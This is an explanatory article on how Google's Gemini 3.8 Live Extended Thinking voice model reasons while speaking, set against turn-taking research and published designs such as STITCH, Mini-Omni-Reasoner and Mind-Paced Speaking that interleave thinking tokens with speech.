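# Reasoning while speaking in Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking model

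## Voice models and the problem of pausing to think

Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking is an artificial intelligence model for spoken conversation. Google released it on 15 September 2026 together with a cheaper model, Gemini 3.8 Live. Users can talk to it in Google's apps or in other companies' products. According to Google, the model can reason about a hard request while speaking. It acknowledges the request aloud, works through the steps in the background, reports its progress and then answers. With earlier voice models, developers mostly had to trade speed against reasoning, because a model that reasoned before speaking left the user waiting in silence.

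### Two ways to build a voice system

The older kind of voice system, which engineers call a cascade, chains three programs. A speech recognition program turns the user's words into text, a text language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesis program reads the reply aloud. The great advantage of a cascade is that it can use any strong text model, but the transcript loses most of what a voice conveys besides words, such as tone and hesitation.

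A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, with no separate transcription or synthesis programs. Google puts its recent Live models in this class. For example, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*, the developer page for the model it released in March 2026, includes the phrase "audio-to-audio".

Neither design is better in every respect. Yang, Fujita and Sudo (2026), in *DuplexCascade*, write that cascades keep the intelligence of a strong text model but often force the conversation into rigid turns, while end-to-end models can listen and talk at once but are hard to keep as intelligent. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Streaming Full-Duplex End-to-End Spoken Dialogue Systems*, likewise found that models which listen and talk at once often lag behind cascades in reasoning. Both papers are about research systems, so their findings may not apply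 to Google's models. Still, this gap explains why reasoning is the ability that builders of speech-to-speech models most want to add.

A language model, whether for text or speech, processes tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. Sound has no ready-made units like these. A microphone delivers a stream of numbers, and the Live API, Google's programming interface for continuous audio and video conversations with Gemini models, natively takes 16,000 of them a second. That is far too many to process one at a time, so speech-to-speech models generally use an encoder, a neural network that compresses each short slice of sound into one or a few tokens. The model then processes these in order, much as it would process text. To produce speech, the model generates tokens and a decoder turns them into a waveform.

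Google has not published these details for Gemini, but its *Live API capabilities guide* states that audio becomes tokens at a fixed rate per second. Ten seconds of slow speech therefore yield as many tokens as ten seconds of fast speech. Tokens that the model never speaks don't correspond to a length of audio, so the model can generate them as fast as the hardware allows.

### Detecting the end of a turn

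Before a voice system can answer, it has to determine that the user has finished speaking. Most systems use voice activity detection, in which a program labels incoming sound as speech or not speech and the system ends the user's turn after a set period of silence. In the Live API, the server waits about 800 milliseconds by default, and Google recommends a value between 500 and 800. Users notice the delay at 2,000 milliseconds, but at 100 or 200 the server ends the turn at natural pauses, so the model receives one sentence as several fragments and its replies get worse.

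Silence is a poor signal that someone has finished speaking. Arora and colleagues point out that voice activity detection cannot distinguish a pause from a completed turn. Someone who says "a table for... four, I think" may pause mid-sentence for longer than the system waits before treating a turn as finished. Developers can shorten the wait by running their own detector on the user's device, which signals the server to stop waiting, but a detector that signals too early will cut people off.

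Some research systems don't use the detector. Arora and colleagues' system alternates between fixed-length blocks of listening and responding. Yang and colleagues did something similar with a cascade, cutting the conversation into very short turns and adding special tokens that let the text model control when to talk. Cascades therefore don't require rigid turns, although they usually have them.

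The same detector also handles interruptions, when the user starts to speak while the model is still speaking. When the Live API detects one, it cancels the reply in progress and discards the unsent part. It also drops any pending tool calls, which are the model's requests to an outside program such as a search or booking system. The developer's application is then supposed to stop playback and clear any queued audio. The session history keeps everything the server had already sent, so it can contain words the user never heard.

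### What thinking tokens do

Suppose a traveller asks a voice assistant: "I land at 14:20 and need fifty minutes to get out of the airport. The bus leaves on the hour and the half hour and takes forty-five minutes. Will I make a four o'clock meeting?" The answer is no, because the traveller gets out of the airport at 15:10, catches the 15:30 bus and arrives at 16:15. A model must work out all three times before it can begin its reply with "No".

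A language model generates one token at a time and does a limited amount of computation for each. If its first token has to be "Yes" or "No", it must do all the arithmetic within the computation for that token. If it first writes out "15:10", "15:30" and "16:15", it can use each step as input for the next, and then it only has to compare two times to answer. Thinking tokens are the units of text that make up this written working. A model generates them before or alongside its answer, and a voice model does not speak them.

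*Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on reasoning in speech models, sets out the simplest arrangement in two steps and names it "thinking-before-speaking". Write *h* for the tokens of the user's audio and *T* for the model. First the model generates its reasoning from the audio alone:

reasoning = *T*(*h*)

Then it generates the reply from the audio and the reasoning together:

reply = *T*(*h*, reasoning)

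A voice model that reasons before it answers cannot start the answer until the reasoning has finished. A designer could have the model read its reasoning aloud, but the paper notes that the listener must then sit through all of it to get to the answer. If the model reasons silently, the listener hears only the answer, but has to wait for it.

How much a voice model gains from reasoning depends on the question. *STITCH* (2025), another speech-model paper, reports that its model, which generates unspoken reasoning, outperformed models without any by 15% on sets of mathematics problems and did about equally well on material that called for no reasoning. So a voice assistant has much more to gain from thinking tokens when it plans a journey than when it answers "What's the capital of Peru?"

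### Five seconds of silence

The cost is easy to work out. If a model generates 500 thinking tokens at 100 tokens a second and does so before it speaks, the user waits

500 ÷ 100 = 5 seconds.

Five hundred tokens is a modest amount of reasoning, under 400 English words. The assumed speed is also realistic. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a news item on the text model Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reports that the model generates 108.6 tokens a second, which would reduce the wait only to 4.6 seconds. The server also takes 800 milliseconds to make sure that the user has finished. Time to first audio, the delay between the end of the user's speech and the first sound of the reply, is then close to six seconds, not counting network delay. It could be longer still, since a chain of reasoning can be any length. *Thinking-while-speaking* (2026), which proposes a way around the problem, describes the delay of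 models that think first as "prohibitive".

People leave much shorter gaps when they talk to each other. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers and colleagues, 2009) compared ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages, by timing answers to yes/no questions in video recordings of natural conversations. In every language, speakers avoided talking over each other and kept the silence between turns short. The mean gap was 208 milliseconds, about a fifth of a second, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds on average, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469. A more recent study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found a mean of 59 milliseconds. The Live API's default wait for silence is by itself longer than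 either mean.

For a machine that has to plan a journey, a quiz experiment provides a fairer standard than casual yes/no questions. Meyer (2023) describes the experiment in *Timing in Conversation*, a review of this research. Participants heard questions such as which film character is also called 007. They answered after 650 milliseconds on average when the decisive clue came early in the question, and took about 300 milliseconds longer when it came late. Both times are slower than in ordinary conversation but well under five seconds.

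Naming a drawing of a common object takes 600 to 800 milliseconds in the laboratory, and preparing a simple sentence can take a second or more, so nobody could answer within 200 milliseconds if they started planning only when the other person stopped. Meyer concludes that people plan their reply while they are still listening, and start speaking when they expect the turn to end. This overlap lets them answer quickly, even though hearing speech makes planning slower and more prone to error.

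Listeners may also take an unexpectedly long gap as reluctance to grant a request, and Meyer cites a study in which speakers felt more connected when responses were quicker. On the telephone, five seconds of silence may sound like a dropped call. A model that must finish reasoning before it makes any sound cannot say "hang on, let me think", as a person who needed that long usually would.

### Gemini 3.1 Flash Live

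Before September 2026, Google let developers choose between faster replies and better answers. On 26 March 2026 it released Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which Wu and Ding (2026) presented in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* as Google's highest-quality voice model so far. The model had a thinking level, which controlled how much it reasoned and could be set to minimal, low, medium or high. Google said it set the default to minimal to keep delay as low as possible. Fortin and Schaeff (2026), in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, told developers that every millisecond of delay detracts from the flow of a conversation. Developers could raise the level for better answers, but replies would be slower.

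Two outside organisations measured how much that helped. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, ran a set of spoken reasoning questions called Big Bench Audio, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reported the results. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, ran Audio MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model can follow complex instructions and reason over a long conversation full of hesitations and interruptions. Google published the Audio MultiChallenge scores in its evaluation of the model.

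| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Thinking level minimal | Thinking level high |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio, correct answers | 70.5% | 95.9% |
| Big Bench Audio, response time | 0.96 seconds | 2.98 seconds |
| Audio MultiChallenge, score | 26.8% | 36.1% |

On Big Bench Audio, two extra seconds cut the share of wrong answers from 29.5% to 4.1%. At 100 tokens a second, two seconds would allow about 200 thinking tokens. This comparison is the clearest published evidence of the conflict between speed and accuracy, because the model and questions stay the same and only the amount of reasoning changes. Developers who kept the default setting got the model's weakest performance.

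The gain on Audio MultiChallenge was smaller, at 9.3 points, but Google's lead there depended on it. In the comparison that Google DeepMind (2026) published, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime 1.5 scored 34.7%, just behind Gemini at the high thinking level and well ahead of Gemini at the minimal one. Improvements other than added reasoning also raised Gemini's score. Google's previous voice model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, scored 21.5% with its thinking set to high, which was lower than the newer model's score at the minimal level.

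Google also announced a score of 90.8% on ComplexFuncBench Audio, a test of tasks that require several tool calls in a row. Google ran the test itself, using synthetic speech it had generated from a written test, and real callers are likely to be harder to understand. Tool calls were a second source of silence in Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, because the model could make them only one at a time and did not begin its reply until the outside program had returned a result.

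### The launch of 15 September 2026

Six months later Google replaced the single model with a pair. Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*, announced them as the company's most advanced live dialogue models. Google recommends Gemini 3.8 Live as the default for most voice agents that need to respond quickly, and Extended Thinking for work that needs more reasoning in the background. Schaeff (2026), in *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*, similarly describes Extended Thinking as the model for complex requests. On launch day Li (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*, reported that Google was already adding Extended Thinking to its own apps.

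The new claim was that the models can reason and speak at the same time. Wheatley (2026), in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*, interpreted the launch as an attempt to address the delay of voice agents, and said both models process speech and thought simultaneously, run tool calls in the background and use early phrases such as "let me check that". Google's developer documentation distinguishes between the two models, describing the reasoning of Gemini 3.8 Live as "interleaved", with no thinking level for the developer to set, and that of Extended Thinking as "background reasoning", with a choice of low, medium or high. Extended Thinking does not offer the minimal level, which was the default in March. That would make sense if reasoning no longer delays the start of the reply, though Google does not give this as the reason.

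A voice model that speaks while it reasons can shorten the silence the user sits through, but speaking does not in itself shorten the reasoning. Five hundred thinking tokens at 100 a second still take five seconds, and the full answer has to wait for them. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) measures the silence as "unmasked silence latency", the total time during which a model is reasoning and the user has no sound to listen to. A model that talks during the wait can bring this figure close to zero and still deliver its answer no sooner than one that thinks in silence.

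## What happens when a user asks a hard question

Google released several demonstration videos with the new models, and their captions show what the company counts as a hard request. In one video, Extended Thinking turns rough sketches and spoken feedback into working React components, which are reusable pieces of a web page such as a menu or a sign-up form, in near real time. In another, it produces complete business plans and custom marketing kits from spoken instructions. TuttoAndroid's *Google alza l’asticella sull’IA conversazionale con Gemini 3.8 Live* (2026) includes both captions, along with two for Gemini 3.8 Live, which guides new employees through their onboarding and plays chess. *谷歌推出最先进实时音频模型*, by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, also lists a booking in several steps, which the model completes with asynchronous tool calls that run in the background while the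 conversation continues.

The booking and the React component keep the user waiting for different reasons. Much of the delay in a booking comes from outside programs that look up seats or take payment, and the model has little to do meanwhile except talk. Producing a component requires working out the layout and writing the code. If the model does this itself, the React demonstration is the better test of whether it can reason and speak at the same time.

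### One request, second by second

Suppose a user holds a drawing of a sign-up form up to the camera and asks for a React component with error messages. The table's timings start when the user stops talking. Only the task comes from Google's caption. The form, the spoken lines and the timings are illustrative, except for the first 0.8 seconds, which is the Live API's approximate default wait for silence.

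| Second | What the user hears | What the model is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Nothing | Waiting while the server checks that the user has finished |
| 0.8 | Nothing | Starting on the request, with the user's speech and the latest camera images |
| 1.3 | "Sure, let me build that." | Acknowledging the request and starting to reason |
| 2.5 | Nothing | Reasoning about the drawing, which has three fields and a button |
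| 5.0 | "I've got your three fields, and I'm adding the error messages now." | Reporting progress while the reasoning continues |
| 8.5 | Nothing | Finishing the component |
| 11.0 | "It's on your screen. Each error message is under its field." | Delivering the result |

A model that did all this work before speaking would leave the user in silence for eleven seconds.

Google's videos are a poor source for real timings. The file name of the business plan video includes "edit-v7", so Google may have cut out some of the waiting.

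### Sound and pictures

The user's application streams microphone audio to Google's server and can also stream video. Schaeff lists video input among the new models' main capabilities because it lets developers build agents that take in what users see as well as what they say. However, the Live API accepts video only as still images, at most one per second. That rate is enough for a drawing the user holds still, but if the user sketches while talking, the model could miss a quick gesture, such as a half-second finger tap on one field.

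Google states that its method for sending live input prioritizes responsiveness over a predictable order. Someone who points at a field and says "make this one bigger" therefore relies on the right image reaching the model at about the same time as the words.

Google limits sessions with video to two minutes, compared with 15 for audio alone, unless the developer uses one of several methods to extend them. The request in the table would take up almost a tenth of a two-minute session before the user had commented on the result, and the demonstration involves repeated feedback.

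### The spoken acknowledgement

According to 李, a phrase such as "let me check that" shows users that the model has started on the task and spares them a long silence. TuttoAndroid compares this to a person playing for time. The phrase fits almost any request, so the model can say it before working out any part of the answer.

The model still has to decide when to give an acknowledgement. A user who asks for the capital of Peru wants to hear "Lima", and "let me check that" would only delay the answer. Google has not explained in its developer guide how Extended Thinking distinguishes hard requests from easy ones, or whether it does so before it starts to reason.

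Developers can also script a similar effect. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* warns that some tool calls can block the model and leave the user waiting in silence, and explains that the Live API avoids this by running tool calls in the background by default. The Japanese version, *Gemini Live API を使用した非同期関数呼び出し*, contains a sample conversation about booking a ticket. The application starts the booking program and sends the model a written instruction to repeat the sentence "I'm booking your ticket now, please wait." While the program runs, the user asks for the time in New York, and the model answers. Once the booking has gone through, the application sends the model the result, and the model tells the user that the flight is booked and a confirmation text should arrive within five minutes.

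In that conversation, the developer wrote the acknowledgement and chose when it would be said. The model had no reasoning to do while the booking ran, so it could answer another question. The stronger claim for Extended Thinking is that the model comes up with the acknowledgement itself and works on a problem while it talks.

### Reasoning after the model stops speaking

The best technical evidence for background reasoning is that a session can remain active after the model's turn ends. The Live API sends speech to the application in chunks, then sends a signal named *turnComplete* when the turn is over. Google warns that while Extended Thinking is reasoning asynchronously, this signal does not mean the session is idle. Developers have to check another field, *interaction_status*, to see whether the session is still in progress.

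In the React example, the server could send *turnComplete* at second 2.5, after "Sure, let me build that", with eight and a half seconds of work left. A sample program for Gemini 3.8 Live in Google's guide collects messages until *turnComplete* arrives and then closes the session. If a developer switched that program to Extended Thinking and changed nothing else, it could close the session right after the acknowledgement.

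The second field also suggests that the model answers a hard request in separate turns rather than in one long spoken reply with thinking during the pauses. It can apparently finish a turn, fall silent and speak again without new input from the user, whereas most voice assistants speak only after the user does.

None of this proves that the model generates speech and reasoning at the same instant. Google tells developers to clear any queued audio after an interruption, which implies that speech can reach the user's device before the device is ready to play it. The model could therefore generate a two-second acknowledgement in a fraction of a second, then reason while the device plays it, and the user would hear no difference.

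Developers can request written summaries of the thinking tokens by changing one setting, and an application could show these on the screen during the wait. For the sign-up form, the user might then read one summary of the reasoning while listening to another, and the two might include different details.

### Progress reports

According to *Developers can create real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live* (2026), The Bubble's rewording of Google's post for developers, Extended Thinking handles complex reasoning in the background and narrates its progress "within the main dialogue". The user therefore hears these updates as part of the conversation.

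A progress report requires more information than an acknowledgement. To say "let me build that", the model only has to detect that the user wants something built, whereas "I've got your three fields" depends on what its reasoning has found so far. Unless the model makes these reports up, some information must pass from the reasoning to the speech before the reasoning is finished.

Developers can choose the voice, the thinking level and the sensitivity of the speech detector, but Google's guide lists no setting for the frequency or detail of progress reports. A driver who cannot look at a screen may want to hear every step of a booking, while someone watching the form being filled in could soon find the same commentary tiresome. A setting called affective dialog lets the model adapt its style to the user's tone of voice. This might help it respond well to an impatient user, but Google does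 not present it as a way to control progress reports.

The user can also talk during the wait. Wheatley says an agent built on the new models can keep chatting while it works on a task it has just received. For instance, a user booking a trip could ask about the baggage allowance while the model compares flights.

### Delivering the result

According to 李, Gemini 3.8 Live handles a multi-step task by responding to the user first, calling its tools in the background, and working the result into the conversation when the task is complete. Extended Thinking presumably finishes such tasks in much the same way, though it may also reason between tool calls.

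The model can report a booking aloud, but users need to see the code for a React component. Google's Live models reply only in audio, and Google suggests that developers who need text use a transcript of the speech. The code in the demonstration must therefore have reached the screen another way. Most likely, the model sent the code in a tool call and the application displayed it.

The voice model could instead have sent a description of the form to a separate text model, which then wrote the code. That would change what the demonstration proves, because Extended Thinking would have been waiting for an outside program, as in the booking, and would have needed to do little reasoning of its own. Google's caption is compatible with either arrangement.

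### Interrupting the model

Under the Live API's general rule, an interruption cancels the reply and any pending tool calls, but Google does not state what happens to background reasoning. Suppose the user says "actually, leave out the password field" at second 6, during the progress report. If the reasoning counts as part of the reply, the model loses its work on the form and must start again. If it doesn't, only the progress report stops, and the model can revise the form it has begun.

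Google's promise that the conversation can continue during a task makes the second reading more plausible. If every remark cancelled the reasoning, a user could not ask about baggage without losing the booking. But the general rule, which applies at second 6 when the model is talking, may not apply at second 4, when the model is silent and there is no speech to interrupt. Google could therefore keep its promise even if remarks made while the model is talking cancelled the reasoning, as long as remarks made while it is silent did not.

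Google's rule for one kind of interruption explicitly covers Extended Thinking. If the application sends the model text marked as a complete turn, this "unconditionally interrupts generation". A developer could use the rule to build a stop button. Google again doesn't say whether "generation" includes the background reasoning, but developers can test this by watching *interaction_status* after they press the button. If the session became idle at once, the reasoning would have stopped too.

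Accidental interruptions could also be a nuisance. People respond to "let me check that" with "okay" or "thanks", and a speech detector doesn't distinguish these words from speech that needs an answer. An "okay" that overlaps with the end of the acknowledgement could cancel the promised work, even though the acknowledgement would remain in the session history. Developers can make the detector less sensitive to the start of speech, but it may then miss a quiet user who wants to interrupt.

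### Speech meant for someone else

During a long wait, users are also more likely to talk to other people. While the model works on the form, the user might turn to a colleague and ask, "Do we really need a password?" For these situations, Google offers a feature called proactive audio, which allows the model not to respond to irrelevant audio. The name is confusing because the effect Google documents is that the model sometimes stays quiet. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* defines the feature more broadly, as letting developers control when the model responds and in what contexts. Developers have to enable it and must use a test version of the interface.

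Proactive audio may not prevent the colleague's question from interrupting the model. The speech detector only registers that someone is talking, and the model needs longer to process the words and determine whether they are relevant. If the server follows its general rule, it will already have cancelled the progress report by the time the model has correctly classified the question as irrelevant. The user would then hear the model break off mid-sentence for no obvious reason. Google does not state whether the model resumes the report afterwards, or whether proactive audio works differently during background reasoning.

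### Open questions about the design

Google wrote its guide for developers, so it covers what they can set and observe. It does not explain how the model works inside, and the press coverage of the launch does not fill the gap. These are the main things that remain unknown:

- Does a single neural network both reason and speak, or does one network reason while another talks? Developers reach Extended Thinking under one name, *gemini-3.8-live-extended-thinking*, but several networks can operate behind one name.
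- How do speech and reasoning share computation? If they take turns, every spoken word delays the answer slightly. If they run in parallel, talking need not delay the answer, but it may require more hardware.
- How much of the reasoning is available to whatever produces the speech? It might have access to every thinking token, or only to an occasional summary.
- How did Google train the model to do both? Natural recordings of people who solve problems aloud are unlikely to come with a written record of their silent thoughts, so Google may have had to create suitable examples. It has also not explained whether training rewarded progress reports for being accurate or only for sounding natural.
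- What makes the model speak during the wait? It could report after each completed step, or whenever a silence has lasted too long.

Google's wording hints at answers to the first two questions. It calls the reasoning of Gemini 3.8 Live "interleaved", which suggests a single sequence in which reasoning alternates with speech. It describes Extended Thinking's reasoning as "background" and "asynchronous", which suggests a process that runs on its own schedule. Researchers have published methods of both kinds. This evidence is weak because the words may only describe how each model behaves from a developer's point of view, and a single network that switched quickly between reasoning and speaking could also appear to reason in the background.

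Developers also can't tell from the outside whether the model alternates between speech and reasoning or generates them in parallel. The server periodically reports how many tokens a session has used and breaks down those in the response by type, such as text or audio, but these totals would be the same in both cases.

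## Published methods for reasoning and speaking at once

A speech-to-speech model generates speech faster than a loudspeaker plays it, so it has time to generate thinking tokens while the audio plays. Since 2025, researchers have published several designs that use this spare time. Unlike Google, they describe their methods in detail and measure how much each one reduces accuracy.

Most of the experiments use mathematics problems read aloud, because the answers are easy to mark and reasoning makes a large difference. The results may not apply to tasks such as booking a trip or writing code.

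### Alternating chunks of reasoning and speech

*STITCH*, by researchers at Microsoft and National Taiwan University, builds on GLM-4-Voice, an open speech-to-speech model that produces its reply in small chunks. Each chunk has 13 text tokens for the next few words, followed by 26 speech tokens that a decoder turns into about two seconds of audio. *STITCH* adds a chunk of thinking tokens to this cycle. While one piece of audio plays, the model generates the next chunk of thinking and then the next chunk of speech.

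The speech has no gaps as long as each new chunk is ready before the previous one finishes playing, and this limits how much the model can think. Suppose a chunk of speech lasts *d* seconds and the model generates *r* tokens a second. While the chunk plays, the model can generate *r* × *d* tokens. The next chunk of speech takes *s* of them, which leaves

*r* × *d* − *s*

tokens for reasoning. On a single Nvidia A100 chip, the researchers' model generated about 80 tokens a second, so its budget was

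80 × 2 − (13 + 26) = 121 thinking tokens.

They set the chunk size to 100, which left a small margin.

On slower hardware, the number of thinking tokens per chunk falls faster than the speed does, because the speech always takes 39 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, only 61 remain for reasoning. The researchers tried shorter chunks of reasoning without retraining the model. With 80 thinking tokens per chunk, it kept about 90% of its accuracy, and with 70 it still did better than a model that did not reason. Using 70 thinking tokens per chunk requires (70 + 39) ÷ 2 = 54.5 tokens a second. On much slower hardware, the method would either leave gaps in the speech or lose its advantage.

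The method has two versions. STITCH-R starts with a chunk of reasoning, so the user waits a little longer for the first sound, while STITCH-S starts with a chunk of speech. The table compares both with two other versions of the same model, one trained to reply without reasoning and one trained to finish all its reasoning before speaking. GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, was the hardest of the five problem sets.

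| Version | Tokens before first audio (GSM8K) | Accuracy, five sets | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 39 | 63.0% | 35.7% |
| All reasoning first | About 399 | 79.1% | 64.9% |
| STITCH-R | Up to 139 | 78.7% | 58.7% |
| STITCH-S | 39 | 78.0% | 56.7% |

At 80 tokens a second, the model that thinks first takes five seconds to generate the 399 tokens it needs to start speaking, while STITCH-S takes half a second to generate its 39. STITCH-S therefore starts to speak as soon as a model that does not reason at all. Its accuracy is on average one percentage point lower than that of the model that thinks first, and eight points lower on the hardest problems.

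Speaking first does so little harm because the first chunk of speech usually just rephrases the question, which requires no reasoning. By the time the model has to say something of substance, it has done some of the reasoning. But in about 5% of STITCH-R's GSM8K answers, the speech contained a number that the model had not yet calculated in its thinking tokens.

To train the model, the researchers assembled about 400,000 spoken questions with written reasoning and spoken answers. They cut the reasoning into 100-token chunks and alternated these with chunks of speech. They removed every example with more reasoning chunks than speech chunks, because these would have taught the model to finish speaking before it finished reasoning.

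That filter points to the design's main weakness: the model has to fit its reasoning into the time it takes to speak the reply. This wasn't a problem on GSM8K, where the average answer had 3.2 chunks of reasoning and 5.7 of speech. But the traveller who asks about a four o'clock meeting wants to hear "No, you'd arrive at quarter past." That takes about two seconds to say, which is long enough to generate one chunk of reasoning. If the problem needed 500 thinking tokens, the model would have to talk for ten seconds while it generated them, or fall silent.

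A chunk of fixed size can also end in the middle of a thought. *Thinking-while-speaking*, from researchers at Huawei, describes a 2026 successor called InterRS that divides the speech at natural pauses instead. Each spoken unit is one small point that a person could say in a single breath, and the thinking before it is about four times as long. The researchers first trained a small model on about 12,000 examples in this format, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes those that score well more likely.

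One part of the score keeps each stretch of thinking short enough to fit behind the speech. If a stretch has *L* words and the target is *T* words, it scores

1 − ((*L* − *T*) ÷ (*T* ÷ 2))²,

or zero if the result is negative. With a target of 40 words, a stretch of 40 scores 1, a stretch of 50 scores 0.75 and a stretch of 60 scores nothing. Another part rewards correct final answers. A third rewards speech that sounds natural when the spoken units are joined together, but only if the final answer is correct, so the model cannot gain by being fluent and wrong.

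InterRS averaged 49.3% on four tests of logic and mathematics, compared with 51.1% for the same base model trained to think first. A version trained to speak a short chain of reasoning without silent thinking averaged 36.9%. The work on fluency also made the model's speech clearer. After training on unrefined data, the model answered a problem about two siblings' ages by saying that their combined age had been "12 + x", but it had never explained what *x* was. With better data and the reward for natural speech, it said that their combined age had been 35. The researchers did not study what happens to the reasoning when a user interrupts.

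### Interleaving token by token

*Mini-Omni-Reasoner* splits the same spare time into much smaller pieces. The model alternates between generating two tokens of its reply and eight thinking tokens. A second network, the talker, turns only the reply tokens into sound. At 100 tokens a second, the model produces 20 reply tokens and 80 thinking tokens. According to the paper, natural speech uses only about 12.5 tokens a second, so the reply stays ahead of the playback.

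This removes almost all of the wait, but the model can easily say something before it has reasoned it through. By the time it has produced ten reply tokens, perhaps seven words, it has generated only 32 thinking tokens. If it began its reply to the traveller with "Yes" or "No", it would be guessing. The researchers call this problem "anticipation drift" and dealt with it mainly through the training data.

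The researchers converted three million written mathematics problems into speech and prepared two streams of text for each. The reasoning stream had to start calculating at once. The spoken stream had to open without giving any results, such as with a few words of context. For the traveller, it could start with "Let's see, you land at 14:20". The researchers then merged the streams in the two-to-eight pattern and used a GPT model to check that no result appeared in the speech before the reasoning had reached it. They discarded the examples that failed.

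They also trained the model in stages, so that it did not have to learn everything at once:

1. They connected the part that processes audio to the language model.
2. They trained the model on mathematics in the usual order, with the reasoning first.
3. They taught it the alternating pattern with written questions.
4. They switched to spoken questions.
5. They trained the talker to produce the sound.

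Even so, the model did not keep to the pattern when it had to keep count itself, so the researchers' software inserts the markers between speech and reasoning while the model runs.

On Spoken-MQA, a test of spoken mathematics, the model answered 77.3% of the arithmetic questions correctly, compared with 64.9% for the model it was built from. On word problems, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 68.1%. Its replies averaged 43 words, compared with 116 for a related model that reads its working aloud. The researchers did not use the same data to train a version that reasons before speaking, so some of the improvement may come from the three million practice problems. The results also don't show how much accuracy the model loses by interleaving reasoning and speech.

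Another drawback of the fixed ratio is that an easy question gets as much thinking per word as a hard one, and a short reply gets little thinking however hard the question is. With four thinking tokens per reply token, a 43-word reply has room for a little over 200 thinking tokens. The Huawei researchers, who started from the same small model, report 74.4% for InterRS on Spoken-MQA and 69.0% for Mini-Omni-Reasoner. This suggests that dividing the speech at natural pauses works better than using a fixed count, although the two models also differ in their training.

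### One model thinks and another talks

Another approach is to have one model reason continuously while another handles the conversation. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper that predates the current voice models, proposed this for agents that converse in text. A Talker replies quickly to the user, while a Reasoner plans, calls tools and forms beliefs about what the user wants. After each round of work, the Reasoner stores its result in a shared memory, and the Talker reads the latest version before it replies.

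The Talker can therefore reply using outdated information, because the Reasoner may not have finished processing the user's last remark. The researchers added a setting that makes the Talker wait when this would matter. They tested the design on a sleep coach, where the Talker could chat about bedtime habits by itself but had to wait for the Reasoner when the user asked for a full coaching plan. Waiting brings back the delay, so splitting the work helps most when the Talker can say something useful before the plan is ready.

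In *Mind-Paced Speaking*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split thinking and speaking between two copies of one speech model, Step-Audio 2. One copy, the Formulation Brain, generates thinking tokens without interruption. After every 80 tokens, it passes its thinking so far to the other copy, the Articulation Brain, which uses it to continue the spoken reply. Neither copy has to switch between thinking and speaking. The researchers consider this switching a weakness of the interleaved designs.

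One of the paper's examples shows the timing. Robin's hair was 16 inches long, he cut off 11 inches, and it grew by 12. The Articulation Brain starts speaking with no reasoning to draw on, saying that the hair started at 16 inches and that he "cut off 11". Meanwhile, the Formulation Brain calculates that 5 inches remained, so the speech can continue with that number. By the time the next stretch of speech ends with "5 plus 12 equals", the Formulation Brain has calculated 17.

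An ordinary model would not reply well from unfinished reasoning, because the reasoning in its training examples is always complete before the reply begins. Wu and colleagues therefore took written reasoning, deleted everything after a randomly chosen step, and trained the model to produce the correct reply from the remainder. They tested one version that waits for the first 80 thinking tokens before speaking and another that starts speaking immediately.

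| Version | Thinking tokens before the reply | Spoken-MQA, all questions | Spoken-MQA, arithmetic with long numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0 | 70.6% | 34.1% |
| All reasoning first | 762 | 93.0% | 88.4% |
| Waits for 80 tokens | 80 | 93.9% | 84.9% |
| Speaks at once | 0 | 92.8% | 71.7% |

At 100 tokens a second, waiting for 80 tokens instead of 762 would shorten the delay from 7.6 seconds to 0.8. Overall accuracy differed by only about one point among the three reasoning versions, which could be chance. Speaking at once lowered scores more in conversation. On the harder English part of URO-Bench, a test of spoken dialogue, the version that speaks at once scored 74.8, against 83.3 for the one that reasons first and 85.0 for the one that waits briefly. StepFun, the company behind the research, used the method in its released model Step-Audio R1.1.

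The two models don't have to be the same size. In *Thinking While Speaking* (2025, revised in 2026), a separate paper despite its title, Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues at the University of Washington pair a tiny Talker with a large commercial model. Their system, ConvFill, is a cascade, so the Talker works with text. The Talker runs on a laptop and has at most 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The Reasoner can be Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and sends its findings as short statements. If the speech is about to run out and no finding has arrived, the software gives the Talker a silence token, which prompts it to fill the time with a remark that fits the conversation.

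The researchers trained the Talker on 290,571 synthetic examples. Of these, 111,552 taught it to fill silence, and the rest taught it to put a finding into conversational words. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the examples, and its filler remarks often hinted at facts that the Reasoner had not yet supplied, so an automatic check rejected any conversation in which the Talker used a name before the user or the Reasoner had. ConvFill came within 6.3% of the accuracy of the large model alone. In a live study, 18 participants ranked it about level with the large models overall and found it much more responsive.

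The closest published match to the sequence Google describes is *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, which researchers at Meta and the Chinese University of Hong Kong released eight days after Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. A large network reasons while a much smaller one, with half a billion parameters, produces short spoken updates. The first update immediately acknowledges the specific request. Later ones follow when the large network reaches an intermediate conclusion and emits a trigger token. The small network only reports on the reasoning, whereas Wu and colleagues' Articulation Brain starts on the answer. The large network delivers the answer when it finishes reasoning.

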